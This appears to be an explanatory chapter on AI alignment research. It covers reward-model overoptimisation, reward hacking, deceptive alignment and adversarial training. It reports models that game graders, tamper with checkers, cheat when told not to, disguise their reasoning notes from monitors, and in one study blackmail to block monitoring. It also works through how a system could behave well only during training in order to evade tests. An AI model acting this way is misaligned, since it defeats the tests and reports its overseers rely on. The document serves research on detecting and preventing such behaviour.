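People judge answers only in the first step. In the third, the reward model scores answers that nobody has compared, and some of its scores are too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose it gives an answer 5 without an apology and 6 with one, though the two versions are equally good. If the language model apologises one time in ten, training favours those higher-scoring answers and makes apologies more common, even if the language model has no information about the grader.

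A similar error reached ChatGPT's users. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

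The search for a grader's mistakes doesn't require training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one the grader scores highest. The language model's parameters never change, so it can't have learned to cheat. But if one answer deserves a 7 and gets it, and another deserves a 6 but gets an 8, the program returns the worse one. The more answers the program compares, the more likely it is to find one that the grader has scored far too high.

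### The reward function as an opponent

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that "in some sense" a learner has an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". Their example was an agent that finds a bug in the code that calculates its reward. To the agent, the bug is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other way of earning reward. They also imagined an office-cleaning robot that could close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, or make messes to clean if it were rewarded for cleaning up.

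Some of the causes they listed are ordinary design errors, but others are harder to avoid. If a reward depends on an abstract idea, such as whether a room looks tidy, recognising it may take a neural network, and adversarial examples can fool neural networks. They were especially concerned about cases where a person gives the reward, since the agent could get more reward by coercing or harming that person.

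Amodei and colleagues noted that the learner may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which could look for situations that the learner rates as high-reward but a human would rate as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks.

Developers of generative adversarial networks also train a system to fool a grader, but that grader keeps learning. A fixed reward model has the same weakness as the fixed discriminator that led a generator to produce only dogs. Amodei and colleagues added that a grader responding to the learner would have to be more powerful than the learner in a "somewhat subtle sense".

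### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much harm this search does. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

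At first both scores rose. Then the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, which the researchers called overoptimisation.

To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model. They used the KL divergence, which takes the log of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages it over the answers the optimised model gives. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gold score for best-of-n sampling followed

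R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first constant sets how quickly the true reward rises at the start, and the second sets how strongly it bends down. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of distance:

| Distance d | Answers compared (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
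| 2 | about 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. At d = 4 the true reward is back to zero, so the answers are no better than they were before optimisation, although the proxy score is the highest in the table. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. If a larger proxy halved β to 0.125, the peak would move to d = 4 and the true reward there would be 2.

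Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same improvement, so distances for the two methods aren't comparable.

The gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is surprising because a more capable learner might seem likely to exploit its grader sooner, but the researchers tried only these two sizes. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In their experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though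 they cautioned that other settings might give a different result.

### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Among answers whose proxy score is 4 points above the mean, the true reward then averages 2 points above its own mean. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises the true reward, but only by half as much as the proxy score.

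Gao and colleagues thought the fall happened mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had been trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may have learned to reward length itself. It would then give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

Gao and colleagues distinguished this from a learner that actively manipulates its grader, which they thought their models were too weak to do. They warned that more capable systems might one day manage it, and that their curves could then stop holding. The experiments therefore show that a search without a strategy is enough to make the true reward fall, but they give little evidence of how much worse a strategic learner would be. They also leave out the errors that people make as graders. One example the researchers mentioned is a robotic hand that learned from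 human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward.

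### More data and graders that adapt

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results but had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in true reward grew roughly in proportion to

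√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't gain more than the best of 2M answers would. The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula also suggests that a developer who lets K grow much beyond log M risks overoptimisation and can expect no further gain.

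Developers can also update the grader during training. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting fresh human choices and training a new reward model at k evenly spaced points. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward rises by βd log k, which is about 1.4 when β = 0.25, d = 4 and k = 4. They didn't test this, and the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large k, since developers could then raise the true reward without limit by retraining more often.

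*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that adapts to changes in the language model's internal signals, so that the language model can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. It trains a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to produce answers that reward models overrate, including a reward model with 340 billion parameters. This attacker is a training adversary that deliberately searches for the errors a learner would otherwise exploit.

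### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models understood the task. When METR asked them about cheating, they disavowed it and showed they knew users didn't want it.

Asking a model to stop hacking had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a set of METR's tests in which a model hacked in 80 per cent of attempts. It hacked just as often when asked not to cheat, and in 95 per cent of attempts when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

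Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which is among the more pessimistic voices on AI risk, but his overview reports evidence on both sides. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. It judged that Opus had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. But more capable models don't always hack more. Cursor found that they generally did, with OpenAI's GPT models as an exception. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. A third group found that more capable models hacked less.

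Hacking can also start with a small amount of bad data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a task in which a model could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the solution. They first trained models on worked examples, and the models learned to tamper with the checker when as few as 1 per cent of the examples contained tampering. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

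### What hacking generalises to

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also become worse in ways that have nothing to do with tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models trained on easy hacks went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward, and standard safety training did not prevent this. It also finds that safety training can lessen or worsen harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the training environment.

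Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied how hacking spreads to other misbehaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After training the model on these problems, they scored it on ten measures of misalignment. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a new system for monitoring it. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

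Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Adding a statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the instructions during training prevented the rise. The model still learned to hack, but it scored about as well on the other measures as models that never hacked. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

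Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as useful and acceptable. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the models without the documents.

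The rewards and the hacks were the same with and without the added words, so the wider misbehaviour depended on whether the instructions treated cheating as permitted, as well as on the high scores. The added words are a limited safeguard, because developers can permit only the cheating they expect. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

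### When helper models are the weak point

A reward model is one example of an AI system that developers use to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the non-profit FAR AI, calls the first system the helper and the second the main system. It argues that most plans for alignment depend on helpers, that all current machine learning systems have exploitable weaknesses, and that these plans fail if the main system exploits its helper.

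How likely this is depends on what the main system gains by fooling the helper and how well it can do so. FAR AI gave its own subjective ratings:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
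| Tools that only inspect or test | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because training optimises the helper's verdict. A tool that only inspects the finished system puts no such pressure on the system, but some pressure returns if developers keep changing the training until the tool finds nothing wrong. Rogero reports such a case. Many models write notes while working on a problem, which developers can read and a second model can search for signs of hacking. When developers made the second model's verdict part of the training score, models could learn to disguise their notes and continue to hack.

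FAR AI's evidence that helpers are weak included the attacks on KataGo, in which its own researchers took part, and the slow progress on image classifiers. It gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society and a 35 per cent chance that they never would. It therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when some components fail. The report also noted that "the 'adversary' might be a relatively stupid optimization process", such as gradient descent. That weakens the comparison with KataGo, where a purpose-built program searched for a way to win. But Gao and colleagues' proxies failed even under best-of-n sampling, a very simple form of search.

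### Whether training contains an adversary

Yudkowsky thinks developers should never be in this position with an advanced AI. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* sets out his rule that they should not run any computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find none. If an AI has an off-switch, developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. He compared guards and barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell, but they don't plan to let the core melt down and rely on the shell to contain it.

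He acknowledged that the rule is hard to follow, because a useful search can contain a harmful one. A capable system that looks for any way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Overoptimisation is similar, because a search for high-scoring answers is also a search for answers that the grader overrates, and developers don't know how to separate the two.

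Ben Pace argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that ordinary research to make AI useful can create adversaries. In most engineering, a slightly wrong design breaks or does something stupid, but a slightly wrong AI may work hard towards some other goal, like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can collapse. Pace did not think that better tools for seeing inside AI systems would necessarily help. If prison guards start watching block 17, he wrote, prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel there will dig it in block 18.

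Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that defending against a powerful adversary is so difficult that it's better to avoid creating one. If developers avoided it, they would still need failures to be very rare, but nothing would be trying to cause them. A random failure could still produce an adversary and become hard to correct, so developers would need to be very confident in their methods for detecting problems. Shah said his view depended on AI improving gradually.

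A reply that set out MIRI's position agreed that nobody should build a powerful adversary, but the two sides disagreed about how hard that is to avoid. MIRI thought that powerful optimisation finds strange loopholes even without hostility, and that developers need the security mindset to keep hostility from arising in the first place. Shah expected that useful systems would have to understand common-sense rules and so would not ruthlessly pursue a simple goal. He also hoped that smaller failures would give warning. The evidence since then supports his hope for warning better than his expectation about common-sense rules. METR's models understood that users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway, but they did it in tests where researchers could see it.

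Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, distinguished the training process from the system it produces. Computer security deals with opponents who are "thinking back", which a misaligned AI would do but the laws that govern training don't. He agreed that the security mindset would be appropriate against such an AI. But he thought that researchers should work on how to train systems that don't exploit their instructions, and that large pretrained models were already enormous progress on this. A critic accepted the distinction but disputed how much it mattered. The critic argued that most choices of loss and training data lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they make those choices, before there is any opponent.

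*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) argues that the conflict arises from training itself. Developers rely on assumptions, for example that the training data contains nothing harmful or that a reviewer will notice bad code. If an assumption is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover the consequences. The developers would then be better off with a less capable system, which the essay considers enough to call the situation adversarial, even without hostility. As an example, it cites the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. Some of the populations evolved to eat more eggs and larvae.

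Gao and colleagues' curve fits this definition closely. Beyond the peak, further optimisation lowers the true reward, so the developer would prefer a weaker search. Their comparison of two model sizes fits it less well, since the larger language model did not exploit its grader more. A commenter raised the more basic objection that a nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can also fail, whether or not it can discover that they are false. The author answered that the assumptions that matter are about the learner itself, such as what it will learn from its data. That narrows the claim, but it makes "adversarial" mean little more than "dangerous if you are wrong about it".

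In an older argument for treating alignment as a security problem, a planner proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the planner is powerful enough and the grader is imperfect, the planner eventually finds a terrible plan that the grader rates highly. The 2024 essay objects that modern systems don't work this way, and its shorter predecessor, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, asks why anyone would build a planner that considers every possible plan rather than plans similar to past ones.

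Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to design a planner whose aim is to get high grades. A plan that fools the grader serves that aim as well as a good plan does, so the planner has a reason to look for the grader's errors. Turner thought developers should instead try to build a system that cares about the outcome. A gardener who wants healthy roses may misjudge a fertiliser, but she has no reason to trick herself into believing that the roses are healthy. On this view, the grader used in training can have flaws, as long as the trained system doesn't end up caring about grades.

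Experiments can address whether systems end up caring about grades. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 information about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, and looked at cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grading program, and more so as training went on.

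## Systems that behave well only while they are being trained

A system might earn high scores while aiming at something else, because it has worked out that low scores lead developers to change it. This differs from o3, which favoured whatever its grading program rewarded. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how ordinary training might produce such a system, and called the result deceptive alignment. Their argument has three premises: training can produce a system with its own objective, this objective can differ from the intended one, and a capable system may then have reason to behave well until training ends. They also raised objections to each premise.

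### An objective that nobody wrote

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that lower the loss, and most of the networks it produces are more like the bottle cap. But a network could also learn to plan, by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that scores best on some internal measure. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser.

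Developers write the loss but not the internal objective, which is whatever happened to work in training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this one of the main distinctions in the paper. The "inner alignment" problem is getting the internal objective to match the loss. The "outer alignment" problem is getting the loss to match what people want, and it includes errors in reward models.

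Planning could pay off when a task comes in many versions. Let P be the total effort that training can spend, N the number of versions, x the network's ability to search for a solution while it runs, and f(x) what it costs training to build that ability. If every version needs a different solution, the effort available for each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Effort spent on ready-made solutions has to be divided among the versions, but the ability to search works in full on all of them. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search ability costs 10:

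| | 5 versions | 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything spent on ready-made solutions | 200 per version | 50 per version |
| Everything spent on search ability | 100 per version | 100 per version |

With these numbers, planning is the better choice once there are more than ten versions. Hubinger and colleagues called their model a toy, but it gives a reason to expect more planning from systems trained on more varied tasks.

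The main objection is that training may never produce a network that plans. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so training can work out most of what the network needs in advance and store it as a large collection of rules of thumb. Gradient descent also moves in small steps that each have to reduce the loss, and half a planning algorithm may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues replied that rules of thumb are not enough for some tasks. The best programs for chess and Go use a search algorithm that people wrote by hand, so a network that learned to play as well without one would plausibly have to develop something similar. This is a reasonable inference about board games, but Hubinger and colleagues admitted that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

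### Goals that look the same in training

Suppose developers train a system to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. A system that seeks doors and a system that seeks red things would earn the same reward, and training could not distinguish their aims because it adjusts systems based only on their behaviour. In a building with blue doors and other red objects, the second system would navigate skilfully to the wrong place, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation in a system that can plan.

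The wrong goal may even have an advantage, because it can be easier to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues compared training to evolution, which selects for spreading genes but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that disliking pain makes unnecessary. They offered this only as an analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

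A developer could respond by varying the training mazes, or by having an adversary pick mazes in which wrong goals lead to low reward. But there may be too many wrong goals to rule out. If training finds goals with short descriptions most easily, and the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million shorter descriptions that training might find instead. At 40 bits, there are about a trillion. These counts overstate the difficulty, because a single blue door rules out every goal that depends on doors being red. The adversary still has to find situations that distinguish the intended goal from every wrong one, though, and some of those situations may be hard to create.

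### Waiting for training to end

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the last premise with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. It will run five times. The first two runs are training, and if it goes to B in either of them, the training program permanently changes its goal to A. After those two runs nothing changes its goal, and the robot knows all of this.

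The robot reaches B only once if it heads there straight away, but three times if it goes to A twice and then to B every time after that. A robot that plans well for its own goal therefore behaves perfectly throughout training. Nobody rewarded it for deceiving anyone, and its developers would think it had learned its task.

The argument needs three conditions to hold:

1. The system's objective extends past the next change to its parameters, so that it matters to the system what its later versions do.
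2. The system can tell that training is selecting it for something, and has some idea what.
3. It expects the threat of being changed to go away eventually, because training ends or because it finds a way to escape correction.

A robot that cared only about the current run would go to B at once, and training would correct it. It is unclear why training would produce a robot that cares about later runs, since the reward for a run depends only on that run. Hubinger and colleagues conceded this, but replied that some tasks might require a longer view, for example if an action in one run permanently affects later ones. In 2025, Shah and colleagues were still least sure of this step in the argument. The condition that the system knows what training selects for looks easier to meet than it did in 2019, because language models learn from text that includes a lot about how developers train them.

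Another objection is that training might correct the system's goal before the system learns to hide it. Each mistake gives training an opportunity to correct the goal. But once the system behaves exactly as training requires, its real goal no longer affects its outputs, and training puts little pressure on it to change. Hubinger and colleagues thought the outcome depended on which happened first, and did not claim to know which would. Hiding the goal also takes computation that an honest system could spend on the task, though they thought the extra computation could be small when the task is complicated. They described their work as speculative.

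*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a later essay, argues that critics focus too much on refuting arguments like these. It treats the arguments as illustrations, so refuting one doesn't show that the problem is absent, and nobody knows how to rule out a misaligned optimiser inside a network. That is a fair point against a developer who claims to have ruled the problem out. But it gives no reason to think the problem is likely, and someone deciding how much to spend on preventing it also needs an estimate of its probability.

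### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between benign and malign failures shows why this case differs from the earlier ones. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it meets a situation it can't handle, as when a classifier misreads a stop sign with stickers on it. The failure is benign even if the person who put the stickers there had bad intentions. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its abilities for a goal nobody intended, as when the code-writing system slips in a security hole so that it can avoid review.

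The line between benign and malign failures isn't always sharp. Christiano gave the example of a system that predicts what a person wants, gets it slightly wrong, and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. The initial error is ordinary, but the powerful search then works against the person. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but he thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable.

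Adversarial training, including Mądry and colleagues' minimax objective, was a response to benign failures. An image classifier makes the same mistakes whether a developer or an attacker is looking for them, so the developer can find some first, and a longer search finds more. But the search may be far too slow. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th would take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, while the world would keep producing situations the developer had not reached.

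The failures of a deceptively aligned system also depend on whether an input looks like part of a test. If it does, the system would behave well for that reason. A search for failures that finds none may therefore mean that the system is safe or that it recognised the search.

### What a million good trials show

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post Hubinger wrote later in 2019, calculates how far testing can reassure developers about a system that occasionally misbehaves at random but is not trying to deceive anyone.

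Let p be the chance that the system behaves acceptably on any one occasion. Before testing, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is what statisticians call a uniform prior. After m acceptable trials and no bad ones, high values of p have become much more likely, with a probability density of (m + 1)pᵐ. The chance that the next n uses all go well is the average of pⁿ under this density:

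∫ (m + 1) pᵐ pⁿ dp = (m + 1) / (m + n + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

n / (m + n + 1)

For a million good trials, this gives:

| Later uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| 100,000,000 | about 99% |

Testing is therefore reassuring only if there are many more trials than uses, which is hard to achieve for a popular product. The uniform prior is cautious, and a developer with good reason to expect rare failures could use a more optimistic one. It also helps if a single failure is survivable, because the chance of two or more failures in the first row is only about 0.01 per cent.

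All of this assumes that trials and uses are independent draws from the same range of situations. If the system can tell them apart, p can differ between trials and use, and the million trials measure only its value in trials. A system that behaves well in every trial but badly at the first real opportunity would pass however many trials were run.

A system could use many clues to tell whether it is still being trained. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned the difference between a simulation and the real world, longer running times, accumulated memories, and the developers' ability to correct mistakes. A developer who removed every clue could never give the system a new kind of problem, but developers usually deploy a system to handle new kinds of problems.

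Removing the clues that distinguish trials from use would help a lot if it were possible. A deceptive system that couldn't tell the two apart could still misbehave at random, in case the trials were over. If its goal is to misbehave at least once in use, and any misbehaviour in a trial would expose it, its best strategy is to behave well each time with probability p, where pⁿ = m / (m + n) for m trials and n uses. With a million trials and ten thousand uses, it would get through the trials only 37 per cent of the time. If it did, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving in use, nearly the same as the honest but unreliable system.

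### Recognising a situation and constructing one

An adversary might try to reproduce the clues by building test inputs that look exactly like real use. This can be impossible even when the relevant clue is known, because recognising a condition can be far easier than constructing an input that meets it. In a thought experiment published by Christiano, a system misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody has been able to find them.

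The inner maximum in the minimax formula covers every allowed input, but training uses only the inputs that the search reaches. For the image classifiers, that gap seemed fairly small. For a system that behaves well only during training, it could be as large as the difference between perfect behaviour and a catastrophe, and running the same search for longer would barely narrow it.

The bad behaviour may still be detectable, because the network must encode the condition in order to check it. A developer who could read the network might find the condition there without ever producing the input that triggers the behaviour.

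### Describing the situation instead

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, makes the adversary's job easier by requiring it only to describe a kind of situation in which the system would behave unacceptably. An overseer then judges whether the system really would, and training penalises the system if so. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable, so the penalty roughly targets malign failures.

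Hubinger's version of the penalty multiplies two estimates:

(chance that the described situation comes up in use) × (chance that the system behaves unacceptably if it does)

Suppose the adversary's description is "the operators can no longer switch the system off". If the overseer puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of unacceptable behaviour in that case at one half, the penalty is the product, 0.0005. Nobody has to stage the situation or fake the evidence for it. Far-fetched descriptions also produce only small penalties, because the overseer gives them a low probability. In Christiano's original version, developers had to exclude some descriptions by rule, such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", since no system could be safe on inputs selected that way.

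The overseer has to judge behaviour that it can't observe. Hubinger planned to build the overseer from the system itself, for example by letting a person consult the system while investigating it. If the system is already deceptive, the overseer may be compromised too, which Hubinger called the recursion problem. He suggested using an earlier version of the system that developers still trust, and checking often enough that the system never becomes able to fool the overseer between checks.

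Even a trustworthy overseer needs several other things to be true:

- When it estimates that the risk is low, the risk really is low.
- If a system is dangerous, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a system that is both useful and able to convince the overseer that it is safe.

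Hubinger thought the last was the most critical. An overseer can fairly easily doubt a network it doesn't understand, but to remove those doubts it must understand the network's workings in enough detail to predict what the network would do in situations that no one can create. He concluded that the approach had little chance of working without some method of making networks this transparent.

A commenter warned that putting the overseer's verdict into the loss might produce a system that merely appears acceptable, which would make bad behaviour harder to find. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He hoped to enforce some easily checked property, such as caring only about the present task, that would rule out deception before it starts. The overseer would then have to cope only with gradient descent exploiting its errors, not with a system deliberately trying to trick it. But experience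 with reward models suggests that even this is difficult.

### Attempts at the relaxed version

Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary alter the system's internal calculations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a method of this kind. They split a network into an early part f, which turns the input x into internal signals, and a later part g, which turns those signals into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes x. Latent adversarial training changes the signals between the two parts:

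minimise over θ [ the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

As before, δ has a maximum size. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a bad behaviour might be easy to trigger from inside the network even when the input that would normally trigger it is hard to find. They weren't trying to resist an attacker who could change the network's internal states, since no attacker would have that access. Some of the internal states they trained on could not come from any real input, which lets the method cover situations nobody has thought of but may also mean that some training goes to states that would never arise.

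They measured image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures and under 18 kinds of attack that none of the networks had trained on. They scored each method by the area under a curve showing its best trade-offs between the two. Latent adversarial training improved this score by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the networks with ordinary adversarial training became less robust to the new attacks than before. On a task of recognising descriptions of injuries in text, however, the advantage was only 1.1 per cent. They also tried the method on behaviour they had planted, and in some settings it made a language model more likely to show that behaviour.

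The adversary in these experiments raised the loss without aiming at any particular kind of misbehaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version from later in 2024, in which the internal changes push the model towards specific harmful behaviours. This is closer to what Hubinger wanted, but developers have to know which behaviours to target. Neither version includes an overseer that judges whether a described situation would lead to disaster.

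The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. For a real network, one method models the inputs as a bell curve and approximates how each layer changes that distribution, up to the detector's output. In the minimax game, the adversary could then choose the distribution of inputs with the highest estimated risk, instead of a single input, and training could reduce that risk.

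The Center argues that such estimates could expose a deceptive system because even a very good one would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Those mistakes might be too rare for any search to find, but they would make a catastrophe more probable than it is with a harmless system, which would almost never produce something so complicated by accident. The argument depends on a detector that catches catastrophes reasonably often, which the Center did not yet know how to build. In its experiments, the new estimates had also not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that draws extra samples from the regions where rare events are most likely.

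## Tests of adversarial training on models that might hide bad behaviour

In theory, a system that recognises a search for failures can behave well until the search ends. Researchers have since tested adversarial training and similar methods on language models. Redwood Research used a classifier that had no aims to hide. Anthropic planted bad behaviour in its models and then tried to remove it. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied commercial models that sometimes acted covertly without being told to.

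### A story writer that must not hurt anyone

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested whether adversarial training could make a system avoid one kind of failure almost completely. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a project that Paul Christiano had proposed. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

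The researchers trained a separate classifier to estimate how likely each new sentence was to contain an injury, rather than training the story writer to avoid injuries. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again, so a failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

The classifier first learned from about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled. The researchers then attacked it in three ways, and trained a new version after each:

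1. Contractors wrote passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

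They also tried rewarding a language model for writing passages on which two classifiers disagreed. It often wrote harmless passages that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output showed mode collapse, so they didn't pursue the idea.

The system discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2 per cent estimated chance of describing an injury. This very strict threshold also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered with unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality.

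### What the attacks changed

To measure failures on ordinary inputs, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages that nobody had altered to fool the classifier. People found injuries in 2,447 of them. The original classifier and the version trained on all three kinds of attack each missed two of these. The researchers estimated that an injury would get through 3.0 times in 100,000 stories with the original classifier and 2.2 times with the final one, a difference well within the margin of error. They would have needed roughly three million labelled stories for each classifier to tell rates this low apart with any confidence.

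The classifier became harder to attack, though the improvement was not large. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Finding a failure in the final classifier with the tool took only six minutes longer than finding one in the original without it.

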